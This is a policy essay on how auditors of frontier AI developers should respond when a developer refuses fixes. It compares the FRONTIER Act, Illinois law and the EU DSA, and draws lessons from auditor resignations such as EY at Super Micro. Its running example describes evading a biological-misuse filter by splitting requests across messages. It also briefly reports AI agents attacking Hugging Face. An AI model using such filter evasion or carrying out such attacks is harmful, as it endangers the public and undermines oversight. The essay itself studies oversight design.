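A better bill would make an IVO immune from liability for anything it told the regulator in good faith, including in voluntary warnings, but would make it pay limited compensation if it had ignored obvious evidence.

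### Keeping a licence after a failure

Since lawsuits would rarely succeed, an IVO's main reason to be careful would be its licence. The bill forbids an IVO to make material misrepresentations knowingly, but sets no fine for doing so. Instead, Commerce must write rules that revoke an IVO's licence in certain cases, including when models it verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence only by showing that:

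- it identified the problem in a report and recommended corrective actions that would have been adequate;
- the failure happened because the developer did not carry them out, and not because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

Suppose an IVO reports that users can get past the developer's biological filter by splitting a request across several messages, and recommends a monitor that reads whole conversations. The developer never installs the monitor, and an attacker uses this method. The IVO keeps its licence if the monitor would have stopped the attack. If it had recommended only retraining the filter, and the attack would still have succeeded, it would lose its licence even though it had found the right problem.

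This gives IVOs a strong incentive to put bad news in writing, because an IVO that softens a finding to please the developer gives up its best defence. It could also produce very long reports, because an IVO can protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness and recommending the most drastic remedy for each. The developer may then overlook the few weaknesses that matter. Commerce could discourage this by requiring IVOs to rank their findings and explain why each remedy is proportionate.

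The rule could also punish an IVO for admitting a mistake. If it approves a model in March and discovers in June that its tests missed a serious flaw, it must send a supplemental report. But that report is evidence that it verified an unsafe model because of its own poor work, and Commerce could revoke its licence on that basis. The IVO could instead stay silent, which is also a ground for revocation, but only if Commerce finds out. Aviation regulators face a similar problem and often treat people more leniently if they promptly report their own errors. Commerce should do the same when an IVO honestly corrects a mistake before any harm occurs.

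An IVO can meet both conditions without having warned anyone with particular urgency. The exception also treats an IVO that made a recommendation once the same as one that protested for months after its recommendation was ignored.

The immunity means that an IVO need not compensate victims even if it was careless, yet under the licence rule a careful IVO could lose its licence for missing a flaw that nobody could have found. It would be fairer to judge an IVO's work by the standard of a competent assessor at the time.

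### Whistleblower protection for the auditor's staff

An audit firm may decide not to report something that one of its employees thinks it should. Whistleblower laws in California and Illinois give that employee only partial protection.

California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish their own employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An auditor's staff do similar work but have a different employer, so the law probably doesn't cover them. California's general whistleblower law helps them more, because it forbids an employer to punish an employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government, and its text does not limit this to violations by the employer. The new rules for registered AI auditors add some protection against the audit firm. None of these laws clearly stops a developer from suing an auditor's employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

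Illinois's SB 315 also focuses on developers' staff. The state's general Whistleblower Act mainly protects reports about the employer's own activities, which for an auditor's employee means the audit firm's activities. An employee who reported that the firm had concealed a finding might be covered, but one who reported the developer's weak safeguard might not.

Federal law fills part of the gap for trade secrets. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an individual may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would cover an auditor's employee who suspected that a developer had broken SB 53. It would not cover an employee who thought a model was dangerous but did not suspect a violation of law, and it protects individuals rather than audit firms. The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers.

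The EU's whistleblower directive gives the broadest protection. It covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers as well as its own staff, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU AI Act. An auditor's employee with reasonable grounds can report to the authorities despite a confidentiality agreement, and can go public if the public interest is in imminent danger. The directive also protects organisations that the whistleblower works for, and it counts the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation. An audit firm could therefore seek a remedy if a developer dismissed it because one of the firm's employees had gone to the authorities.

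## What an auditor can do when the developer will not fix a problem

An auditor that stays in the engagement after reporting a serious finding can check any repair, change its conclusion, and tell others that the developer has not acted. How far it should go depends on why the problem remains.

### Refusal, delay, partial correction and disagreement

Suppose an auditor finds that users can get past a biological filter by splitting up their requests, as in the earlier example, and recommends a monitor that reads whole conversations, but the developer refuses to install one. The auditor should ask for the decision in writing, with the reasons and the name of the person who made it. It should then take the refusal to the board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes such problems. Further meetings with management would probably achieve little and would delay the report to the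 regulator.

A developer may instead agree to install the monitor and then miss the date. Engineering projects often run late even when the developer is acting in good faith, so the auditor shouldn't treat the first missed date as a refusal. It should ask for a new date and for temporary protection, such as blocking the riskiest biology questions until the monitor works. The block costs the developer some business every day, which gives it a reason to finish. If the developer rejects the block and misses the second date too, the auditor should treat the delay as a refusal.

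Partial fixes are easy to overrate. Suppose the developer installs the monitor in its chat app, where 80 per cent of conversations take place, but not in the programming interface that other companies use to build on the model. The danger has hardly fallen, because a competent attacker will use the interface, yet the developer may report that the repair is 80 per cent complete. The auditor should test the part that the developer left unmonitored.

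The developer may also propose a better repair. It might argue that the monitor would invade users' privacy, and offer to retrain the filter to recognise split requests instead. The auditor should not insist on its own design, partly because it would later have to judge how well that design worked. The two sides can agree on a test before the work starts. For example, ten specialists could have a week to defeat the new filter, and the repair would fail if any of them succeeded. If the two sides cannot agree on a test, the committee should get a second opinion. The temporary block should stay in place until then, because otherwise a developer could avoid any repair by prolonging the argument. A privacy objection is probably not sincere if the developer first raises it after missing three deadlines.

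### The FRONTIER Act's corrective-action cycle

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives gives very large developers a fixed timetable for answering an IVO. If the developer receives an assessment report on 1 June, the steps are:

1. By 15 June, the developer sends the IVO a written description of what it has done or intends to do to implement the recommended corrective actions.
2. Within seven days of receiving that description, and so by 22 June at the latest, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether these actions are adequate.
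3. By 1 July, the developer sends the Under Secretary of Commerce a post-assessment report, which includes its framework, a summary of the key findings and the IVO's opinion.

After a supplemental report, the whole cycle takes 21 days instead of 30.

The IVO must judge whether the developer's actions would reduce the risk enough, so it can approve a repair other than the one it recommended. This helps when the two honestly disagree about how to fix the problem. But in a week the IVO can usually judge only a plan, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing the repair. The next regular assessment could be almost six months away, although the Under Secretary can order an earlier one to check the repair.

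The regular post-assessment report has to include the IVO's opinion of the developer's plan, but it doesn't have to include the plan itself. After a supplemental report, the Under Secretary would receive both the plan and the opinion. Commerce could issue a regulation requiring the regular report to include the plan too, since the bill lets it add to that report's contents.

A developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to send the required documents, refusing the IVO access or misrepresenting material facts in the post-assessment report. The penalty provisions do not mention refusing a recommended repair, and no clause orders the developer to carry one out. A developer that sent its description of actions ten days late could owe up to $10 million, but one that replied on time that it would not install the monitor would apparently owe nothing. A court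 might decide that a bare refusal does not count as a description of actions, but the bill doesn't require the developer to give reasons. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the penalties for developers and mentions no duty to follow an IVO's recommendations.

A refusal could still break another part of the bill. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, and the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction as well as a penalty. If a developer has committed in its framework to running a monitor, it can't lawfully refuse to run it. But it could delete that commitment if the new version of the framework met Commerce's minimum requirements. If the change was material, the developer would have to publish a justification within 30 days. Commerce might be able to prevent this by requiring every framework to include a commitment to adopt the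 IVO's corrective actions or an alternative that the IVO finds adequate.

The bill also requires Commerce to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This clause appears among the rules for licensing IVOs, so it may concern only an IVO's own failings. Even if it also applies to developers, the penalties for this part of the bill don't expressly cover a breach of such rules. Congress could settle this by stating whether a developer must adopt an adequate fix.

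The public might learn about the recommendation but not the developer's refusal to follow it. A developer must publish a redacted copy of the assessment report, but nothing requires it to publish its response or the IVO's opinion of that response. If the developer continued to refuse, the next assessment would probably repeat the finding.

A developer may be safer openly refusing to fix a problem than promising a fix and abandoning it. If the post-assessment report includes a promise to install the monitor by August and the developer drops the plan, the IVO must send a supplemental report. If the developer refused from the start, there is no dropped plan to report. The bill should therefore have Commerce act whenever an IVO considers a developer's response inadequate, whatever the developer promised.

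### Adopt or explain under the Digital Services Act

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), the audited company, which corresponds to the AI developer, must give reasons when it rejects an auditor's advice. The rule applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's overall opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who gives either of the last two must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them.

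The platform then has one month to adopt an implementation report. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify why and describe any alternative measures it has taken to correct the violations the auditor found. It sends the audit report and the implementation report to the European Commission and a national regulator, and publishes both within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential or sensitive material from the public versions.

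The platform can choose how to comply, but an explanation doesn't excuse a violation. The Commission can still fine the platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The first 19 services the Commission designated under these rules published their reports in late 2024. Many received negative opinions, but a negative conclusion on one obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that breached one advertising rule would get the same opinion as one that breached ten rules.

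Measuring whether the rule changes platforms' behaviour would require a count of the recommendations that platforms adopted, replaced or rejected. The DSA does not require anyone to make that count, and no reliable total is available to compare with the 19 services. Outsiders can use the reports to check whether a particular platform refused to make a particular fix and how it defended the refusal, but the reports do not show how often auditors persuade platforms to change.

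The Commission has not relied on the audits to enforce the DSA. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the law, for a misleading blue checkmark, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers seeking data. It opened the case in December 2023, before the first auditors finished their work.

The DSA's timetable is also too slow for frontier AI. The rules began to apply to the first services in late August 2023, so the public might not have read about a failure from that week until late November 2024. A developer could replace a model more than once in those 15 months.

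The FRONTIER Act improves on the DSA by requiring the auditor to judge the developer's response within days, whereas under the DSA a platform's auditor might not do so until the next annual audit. The DSA is better at exposing refusals, so an AI law could combine the two by requiring the developer to justify any refusal within 14 days and publish its reasons alongside the auditor's reply.

### Qualified opinions, adverse opinions and disclaimers

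Financial auditors can withhold a clean opinion in three ways. They give a qualified opinion if the accounts are fair except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion if the accounts as a whole are misleading. If they could not get enough evidence, they may issue a disclaimer, which means they decline to give an opinion. Neither Illinois's law nor the FRONTIER Act requires AI auditors to use these categories, but the categories would help readers understand what a finding means for a model already in use.

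| Opinion | Example at an AI developer | What should happen to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | The developer followed its framework, except that it skipped one test of the filter | It can stay in use, with limits on the affected capability until the developer runs the test |
| Adverse | Users can easily defeat the filter, and no other safeguard would stop them | The committee should restrict or withdraw it until a repair works |
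| Disclaimer | The developer withheld the records that could show whether the filter works | The committee should restrict the affected capability if the evidence does not arrive by a short deadline |

Accountants choose between a qualified and an adverse opinion partly by how widely a problem affects the accounts. AI auditors should not use this criterion, because a single weak filter may affect only a small part of a developer's work and still give an attacker everything they need. If a fault leaves a clear route to catastrophe, the auditor should give an adverse opinion even if every other control works well. A missed test with no sign of danger should lead only to a qualified opinion. Opinions given on this basis would be more informative than those under the DSA.

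A developer could withhold damaging records to get a disclaimer of opinion instead of an adverse opinion, so the auditor should explain who caused the gap in the evidence. If the developer caused it and could close it, the committee should treat the disclaimer as seriously as an adverse opinion. Evidence may also be missing for innocent reasons, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to test for a new kind of deception. In that case, the auditor should describe the uncertainty and recommend limiting use in proportion to the possible harm.

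The auditor may also learn that an earlier clean opinion was wrong. Under US auditing standards, a financial auditor that discovers facts that would have changed its report must ask the company to tell the people relying on the report. If the company refuses, the auditor tells the directors, regulators and anyone it knows is relying on the report to stop relying on it. An AI auditor needs a contractual right to do the same. Without it, a developer could keep advertising a favourable audit after the auditor had found a serious flaw.

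New opinions should also name the version of the model they cover and the changes that would make them lapse. A company's accounts for last year stay the same after the auditor signs them, but a developer can give a model new tools the day after the auditor signs an opinion on it. An opinion on a model that could only answer questions gives little assurance once the model can run programs on its own.

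An adverse opinion on a listed company's accounts has consequences because the SEC and the stock exchange act on it. The SEC does not normally accept annual accounts without a clean opinion, and a company that fails to file acceptable accounts can eventually be delisted. An AI auditor's adverse opinion might alarm customers, insurers and investors, but no American law requires a developer to withdraw a model because of it.

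### Release and training that depend on an audit

A developer could promise in its framework not to release a model until an auditor had found its safeguards adequate. Legislators could also make that finding a legal condition of release. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to have a current registration to develop, release or operate a frontier model, but a registered developer can release a model even if its IVO objects.

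ARI, a US advocacy group, criticises the bill for letting developers decide whether a high-risk model's benefits justify its release, even though they have a strong incentive to release it. An opinion article in Accounting Today objects that the bill addresses problems only after someone discovers them. A condition on release would address both complaints, because the developer would have to persuade an outsider before exposing the public to the risk.

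The EU already gives private organisations this kind of power over medical devices. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, a private assessor that a national authority designates and supervises. If a device no longer meets the requirements and the manufacturer does not correct the fault in time, the notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The system has sometimes failed badly. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone although a notified body had certified its quality system. PIP had hidden the silicone from inspectors, and an AI developer could hide a damaging test result in the same way.

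A private auditor with a veto over AI models would hold public power without answering to voters. Its decision could deprive millions of people of a useful product, or give one developer months to overtake another. A veto would also make the auditor's errors more harmful. The auditor might be too cautious, since it would take much of the blame for a catastrophe but receive little credit for a model's benefits, or too lenient if the developer chose and paid it.

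American courts might object too. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 2025 it upheld a subsidy programme for telephone and internet services, partly because the private company that helped run the programme answered to a federal agency. A law that gave an IVO the final decision would be harder to defend than one that let officials review and reverse the IVO's decision.

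The auditor also needs a standard to apply. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants lawmakers to define what an AI audit would measure before they require one. His concern matters more if a failed audit can block a release. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports having licensed IVOs judge whether a framework is adequate because detailed technical standards in a statute would soon become outdated. The bill compromises by requiring Commerce to approve each IVO's methods, including how it will prescribe corrective actions and check that the developer carries them out. Commerce could deny a licence to an applicant that has no plan for what to do when a developer refuses to fix a problem.

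A temporary pause would be easier to justify than a permanent veto. An adverse opinion could block a release for ten days, for example, while the regulator decided whether to extend the pause. If the regulator did nothing, the developer could go ahead. The auditor could therefore delay a rushed release, but officials would be responsible for any longer delay. A mistaken ten-day pause on a model that would have earned $5 million a day would cost the developer $50 million, so the law should require the auditor to state its evidence and should let the developer ask for a faster decision.

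The condition should be strictest where the developer cannot reverse its action. An unresolved adverse opinion should therefore bar the developer from publishing a model's weights until the regulator decides. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw access later, although it can't undo harm already done. Training is easier to pause, because the developer can save the model and resume from that point, but idle computers are expensive.

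Conditions on training are harder to monitor because no outsider sees a training run begin. The framework should specify when the developer needs the auditor's conclusion, such as before a tenfold increase in computing power or before the model can change the company's own code. Waiting until release would be too late for some dangers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, used a model OpenAI had not released.

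Developers can adopt such conditions now, without waiting for legislation. According to Keith, neither Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Voluntary conditions would give auditors and developers some experience before legislators decide whether to make them compulsory. But a board can usually repeal a condition it has adopted, and is most likely to do so when a competitor is about to release something better.

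### Why only a regulator can order a halt

Even a contract that lets the auditor veto a release would be difficult to enforce. If the developer released the model anyway, the auditor would have to sue. It might struggle to prove that it had lost money, and the model could be public for weeks before a court ruled. The developer could also end the contract. In either case, the auditor could refuse to sign a favourable report and warn anyone it was free to warn, but this would not stop the developer from running the model.

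A government order does not depend on the developer's consent. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped the developer break the order, which might include a company that hosts the model. The auditor has no contract with most of these parties. Officials can also compare warnings from several auditors and find out whether a competitor's model has the same weakness. If it does, stopping only one developer might move the danger elsewhere.

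The regulator needs the power to order a repair without ordering an emergency halt. The July bill gives Commerce no clear authority to do this when an IVO finds a developer's response inadequate but the risk is not imminent. Congress could let the Under Secretary set a deadline for an adequate repair, after hearing from the developer, and impose the bill's usual penalty of up to $1 million for each day the developer misses it. In the example, the Under Secretary could give the developer 30 days to make the filter withstand split requests, by any method it chose, and have the IVO test the result.

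## Whether resignation is an adequate remedy

An auditor that cannot get a dangerous fault corrected may decide to resign. In most countries it needs nobody's permission, and financial auditors have long treated resignation as their last resort. How much a resignation helps the public depends mostly on what the auditor tells other people before leaving.

### Four ways an engagement can end

Suppose a developer refuses to install the monitor that its auditor recommended for a weak biological filter. The auditor could make a silent resignation, giving no reasons to the regulator or the public, or a disclosed resignation, explaining its reasons to the regulator, the public or its successor. The developer may also act first, by dismissing the auditor during the contract or declining to renew it.

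| Departure | Who decides | What outsiders usually learn if no rule requires more |
|---|---|---|
| Silent resignation | The auditor | At most, that the auditor has gone |
| Disclosed resignation | The auditor | The auditor's reasons |
| Dismissal | The developer | The developer's reasons, if it gives any |
| Non-renewal | Either side | Often nothing, because the contract simply expires |

A developer can easily avoid having to explain the dismissal of a critical auditor by inviting the auditor to resign or by waiting a few months for the contract to run out. The Illinois General Assembly made waiting especially easy by requiring large developers to retain an auditor "annually", so no engagement has to last more than a year. A rule that covered only resignations would miss most of these cases.

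### The case for resigning

Defenders of resignation argue that it protects the auditor's integrity, warns others that something is wrong, and deprives the developer of an audit it needs.

Protecting the auditor's integrity is the easiest reason for resigning to defend. If managers have lied to the auditor, any further report would rest on evidence the auditor does not trust, and its name would reassure people who ought to be worried. But resigning ends only the auditor's future work. An earlier favourable opinion remains in circulation unless the auditor also withdraws it. An auditor that still has access can protect its integrity just as well by staying and giving an adverse opinion, which gives readers much more information than a resignation.

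A silent resignation is a weak warning because auditors also leave for ordinary reasons, which are common in frontier AI. Pilots end after a few weeks, key staff take jobs at developers, and an evaluator may drop one company to avoid a conflict of interest with another. Suppose, with invented figures, that one engagement in ten involves a serious problem the developer will not fix, and that auditors resign from 60 per cent of those engagements and 10 per cent of the others. An unexplained resignation then means a 40 per cent chance of a serious problem. If auditors resign from only 20 per cent of the bad engagements because they fear losing access, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. In both cases, outsiders cannot tell whether the auditor left over a weak filter, stolen weights or a fee dispute.

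An auditor's resignation is also of little use as a warning unless someone acts on it. Investors in a listed company can respond by selling their shares within minutes, but OpenAI has no publicly traded shares. Investors also react mainly to their own expected losses, so they might ignore a resignation over a danger to other people.

How much an auditor's resignation costs the developer depends on the law. In Illinois, a developer whose auditor leaves in March can hire another and still complete its audit for the year. If it never does, the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, a very large developer that fails to retain an IVO could owe up to $1 million a day, or up to $60 million for a two-month gap. The bill gives developers time to find their first IVO but no grace period for replacing one, so a resignation could lead to these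 penalties.

A shortage of IVOs would increase that leverage at first, because a developer could not comply at any price if every other IVO was busy. But an Attorney General might hesitate to fine a company for failing to hire an auditor when none was available, and Commerce would be under pressure to license weaker applicants. The model would keep running in the meantime, because neither Illinois nor the bill suspends a model when its developer loses its auditor.

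Threatening to resign may therefore be more effective than resigning. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving a failing organisation and staying to complain. The possibility of exit can make managers take complaints seriously, but an auditor that has resigned can no longer use that threat or complain from the inside.

### What the public loses when the auditor leaves

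After several months of reading decision records, the auditor may be the only outsider who knows which engineer found a weakness in a filter and which executive ignored it. If the auditor resigns, it loses its access that day and may leave without the evidence, because the Illinois General Assembly lets developers forbid auditors to copy or keep documents. A successor would have to find the same records again without knowing that they exist.

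The developer usually chooses the resigning auditor's successor, and it now knows which questions it would rather avoid. Accountants call the search for a more agreeable auditor "opinion shopping". Even an honest successor may have less experience with biological risks, or accept a narrower scope that leaves out the filter.

Confidentiality terms can outlast the contract, so an auditor that resigns may be unable to say why, while the developer is free to describe the parting as amicable. A settlement can make this worse if the auditor promises not to criticise the developer in return for its outstanding fees.

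If an auditor's resignation has few consequences for the developer, the developer may encourage it. Managers who want an auditor gone can delay documents, cancel interviews and dispute every sentence of a draft until the auditor resigns. Over several years, scrupulous auditors would leave the work to more tolerant ones. A few resignations could be enough to cause this shift, because there are only a handful of developers and not many more auditors.

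### Rules that make a departure informative

Legislators have dealt with the same problem in company accounts, and four countries have chosen noticeably different solutions.

| Country | Companies covered | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Companies that report to the SEC | The company announces the departure publicly within four business days, and the auditor writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the announcement |
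| United Kingdom | Public and private companies, with exceptions | The auditor gives the company a statement of its reasons and notifies the audit authority |
| Australia | Public companies | The auditor gives ASIC its reasons and needs ASIC's consent to resign |
| India | Listed companies and their material subsidiaries | The auditor finishes its current report before leaving, and the company discloses the auditor's reasons |

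The American announcement, under Item 4.01 of the SEC's Form 8-K, covers resignations, dismissals and auditors who decline to stand again. The company must say which of these happened, describe certain disagreements with the auditor during the previous two financial years, and disclose specific warnings, such as that the auditor could no longer rely on what management told it. The auditor's letter makes it risky for the company to leave something out. But if there were no such disagreements or warnings, the company does not have to explain the departure. The rule covers only the accountant who audits the financial statements, so Anthropic would have to announce the loss of its financial auditor but not of an evaluator that had found its safeguards inadequate.

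Sections 519 onward of Britain's Companies Act 2006 require an auditor that leaves a listed company, bank or insurer to send the company a statement of its reasons, however the engagement ended. If the statement describes matters that shareholders or creditors should know about, the company has 14 days to send it to shareholders or ask a court to block it. The court can do so if the auditor is using the statement to give needless publicity to defamatory claims. An auditor of an ordinary private company does not have to give reasons if it leaves at the end of its normal term. An AI law should not copy that exception, because a private developer could then remove a critical auditor quietly by waiting for its term to end.

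Australia goes furthest in keeping the auditor in place. Its corporate regulator, ASIC, can refuse an auditor's request to resign. Nobody can use the reasons in the request as evidence against the auditor in court, which allows the auditor to be frank. The consent rule does not apply to Australia's proprietary companies, which are privately held, so a similar rule for AI developers would have to include privately held companies expressly.

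India's securities regulator wrote its rules on auditor resignations in October 2019, after a series of auditors abruptly left listed companies. An auditor that resigns within 45 days of the end of a quarter must first finish its report on that quarter. If it resigns later, it must also report on the next quarter. If it has already signed reports on the first three quarters of the year, it must complete the full-year audit. An auditor that cannot get information from management must take the matter to the chair of the audit committee and, if that fails, say in its report what it could not establish.

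Indian authorities have since made clear that auditors cannot escape responsibility by resigning. In May 2023 the Supreme Court held that proceedings to punish an auditor for involvement in fraud could continue after the auditor had resigned. The following month the National Financial Reporting Authority, which regulates auditors, said in a circular that a resigning auditor must still report suspected fraud to the government. In the United States, Section 10A already applies a similar principle to an auditor that resigns at the last stage of escalation.

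A case from the same years supports the Indian position. In June 2019 Price Waterhouse & Co, one of two auditors of the finance company Reliance Capital, reported suspected fraud to the government and resigned. The other auditor stayed and signed the accounts, and in 2024 the National Financial Reporting Authority fined it 30 million rupees for failings in that audit, including a lack of scepticism. Price Waterhouse's resignation did not make the remaining auditor more careful, but its report gave officials something to compare with the accounts.

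### What studies of auditor changes have found

American companies must announce auditor changes, so researchers can compare resignations with dismissals. In *Litigation Risk and Auditor Resignations* (1997), Krishnan and Krishnan found that companies whose auditors resigned tended to have a higher risk of lawsuits than companies that dismissed their auditors. Shu's *Auditor Resignations: Clientele Effects and Legal Liability* (2000) similarly linked resignations to rising legal exposure, but also to a poor match between a company and its audit firm, which often involves no wrongdoing.

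Investors seem to treat an auditor's resignation as bad news. Wells and Loudder found in *The Market Effects of Auditor Resignations* (1997) that share prices fell on average when companies announced that an auditor had resigned. This does not show that the resignations improved anything. Companies that lose auditors often have other bad news at the same time, and a lower share price does not correct faulty accounts.

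*Auditor Resignations and the Market for Audit Services* (Raghunandan and Rama, 1999) found that the largest audit firms were less likely to take on a client after a resignation than after a dismissal. This gives limited support to the fear that a weaker auditor will replace one who resigns. Large firms may avoid these clients because they are risky, and a smaller firm may still do a good audit.

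The studies provide more evidence about what an auditor's resignation signals than about whether it is an adequate remedy. All of them concern companies with traded shares, public filings and dozens of possible successor auditors. A frontier AI developer may have none of these. There have been too few audits of AI developers for a comparable study yet.

### Super Micro and EY

In 2024, EY resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers for AI data centres, and gave a reason. The dispute concerned the company's accounts and governance, not the safety of a model, but later events show what a disclosed resignation can achieve under a strong disclosure rule.

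EY was doing its first audit of Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Super Micro's shares jump after server maker says review finds no evidence*. In late July 2024, EY told the audit committee that it had concerns about the company's governance and transparency, and about whether the company was communicating fully. Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* reports that EY also doubted whether the audit committee and the wider board were able and willing to act independently of the chief executive, Charles Liang. The board responded by appointing a special committee to investigate.

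EY resigned on 24 October, before the committee had finished. In its letter, which Capital Brief quotes, EY wrote that new information meant it could no longer rely on "management's and the Audit Committee's representations", and that it was unwilling to be associated with the company's financial statements. This wording closely follows the SEC's list of warnings that a company must disclose. Investors therefore learned what kind of problem EY had, but not what the new information was.

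Super Micro announced EY's resignation on 30 October, the last day the SEC's rule allowed. Bloomberg Tax's *Super Micro Says Auditor Ernst & Young Resigned Amid Review* (2024) reports that the company said it disagreed with EY's decision and did not expect to restate its accounts, and that its shares fell by about 32 per cent before the market opened. Capital Brief put the fall at more than 34 per cent, to $32.30.

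A week later the company announced that the special committee had found no fraud, but the company could not say when it would file its annual report. The shares fell again, by more than 27 per cent, according to Capital Brief's *Super Micro shares tumble on governance uncertainty*. Investors were evidently worried about the missing accounts as well as EY's reasons, so the October fall does not measure the effect of the resignation letter alone.

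Losing a required audit put pressure on Super Micro. Nasdaq could have delisted it for failing to file its reports, and the company had about a week left in its grace period when it hired BDO on 18 November (Fortune, 2024). It had found a new auditor in 25 days. BDO is one of the largest firms outside the Big Four, so the change fits the pattern Raghunandan and Rama described.

On 2 December the special committee cleared management and the board of misconduct and concluded that, contrary to EY's concerns, the audit committee had acted independently. The special committee also recommended appointing a new chief financial officer and a chief compliance officer, according to Fortune (2024). The company filed its late reports in February 2025, 124 days after EY resigned. Fortune (2025) reported that the company blamed EY for the delay and said the investigation had cost $18.6 million by then.

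In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two others with conspiring to smuggle servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Liaw was a director and senior executive of the company. Prosecutors allege that an intermediary in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025 (STL.News, *Super Micro Faces New Shareholder Investigation*, 2026). They also say the conspirators set out thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

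Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that Supermicro's special committee reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence of attempts to get round the controls. According to the dates in the court records, the alleged scheme was under way at the time. The committee had also wanted the company to replace its chief financial officer, David Weigand, immediately, but he was still in the job 20 months later.

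Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that another defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty. Prosecutors have not charged the company. In August 2026, a second board investigation found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme, but the company has received subpoenas from a grand jury and the SEC. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that Singapore's government complained in November that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent with Singapore's inquiry, and that the company disputes this.

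The smuggling indictment does not prove EY right, because EY's known concerns were about governance and financial reporting, and no public evidence shows that it knew of any smuggling. Nor has the company had to restate the accounts in question. EY's resignation was arguably an effective warning but a poor remedy. It drew immediate attention and helped to force a costly review, but the board chose who carried out the review, and the company ignored the review's most important personnel recommendation. Because EY gave no facts in its letter, outsiders could not check whether the committee had answered its concerns.

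A safety auditor that left an AI developer in the same way would have less effect. No rule would require the developer to announce the departure within four days, and no stock exchange would threaten to delist it for lacking a safety audit. If a new audit then took 124 days, the model would be in use throughout. The earlier example of a missing monitor used an invented 1 in 10,000 daily chance of catastrophe. At that rate, the total chance over the 124 days would be about 1.2 per cent.

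### How the AI laws treat the end of an engagement

Illinois's law has no rule on an auditor's resignation, dismissal or replacement. Nor does section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, which governs IVOs.

The gap in Illinois would allow a developer to suppress a finding. A developer's duty to publish begins only with the final report, so one that sees a damaging draft could dismiss the auditor, hire another firm and publish that firm's report instead. The second report must list the people who carried out the audit, but it does not have to mention the first auditor, and nobody would have to tell the state that there had been one.

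The FRONTIER Act makes this harder because an IVO reports directly to the Under Secretary. But the duty to send regular reports falls on the IVO the developer has retained, so if the developer dismissed it in the fifth month of its first assessment, it would arguably not have to report anything to the government. An IVO that had already determined there was an imminent catastrophic risk would still have to refer it within 72 hours, since resigning would not undo the determination, but one that left before deciding would not.

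The record-keeping rules in the U.S. House of Representatives text have a similar weakness, because they cover only materials that support an assessment report. If the IVO leaves before it completes a report, the rules may not cover its working papers, and officials could have no clear right to see the papers that would explain the departure.

Commerce would probably notice a change of IVO when a new name appeared on the next assessment report, which could be almost six months later. It could then order an extra assessment. The bill lets the Under Secretary demand a report from "a licensed IVO", not necessarily the current one, so officials might be able to make the former IVO put its findings in writing. Commerce could also close most of these gaps itself, because the bill lets it make any other rules reasonably necessary for overseeing IVOs.

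The Government Accountability Office would have to report to Congress every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence. It should also report how often IVOs stop auditing a developer and why, so that legislators could see whether developers were replacing IVOs that criticized them.

### A fuller duty for departing auditors

Combining the best parts of these rules would make a departure useful to the people who remain. An AI auditor should have four duties when an engagement ends, whoever ended it:

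1. It reports every unresolved serious finding before it leaves, even if its work is unfinished.
2. It gives its reasons for leaving, or its understanding of why the developer dismissed it, to the board and the regulator.
3. It briefs its successor.
4. It stays until a successor is ready, for up to 90 days, unless it has lost its independence.

The auditor has to report before it leaves, because afterwards it can no longer check facts or question witnesses. The report should separate what the auditor has confirmed from what it only suspects. If the auditor suspects an imminent catastrophic risk, the usual 24-hour limit for a warning should apply, and resigning should not extend it. An IVO would have its own reason to record everything, since its licence may later depend on having identified the problem.

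A short form with fixed questions would work better than a free-form letter for explaining why an auditor resigned. EY's letter shows how little a carefully worded sentence can reveal. On the form, the auditor would state whether the developer refused it access to anything, whether the two sides disagreed about how serious a finding was, and whether anyone offered or threatened anything in connection with its conclusions. The developer should be able to add a reply but not edit the answers. The regulator should receive the complete form within seven days, and the public should learn within four business days that the auditor is leaving and whether it has unresolved serious findings. Any settlement that forbids the auditor to answer the questions should be void.

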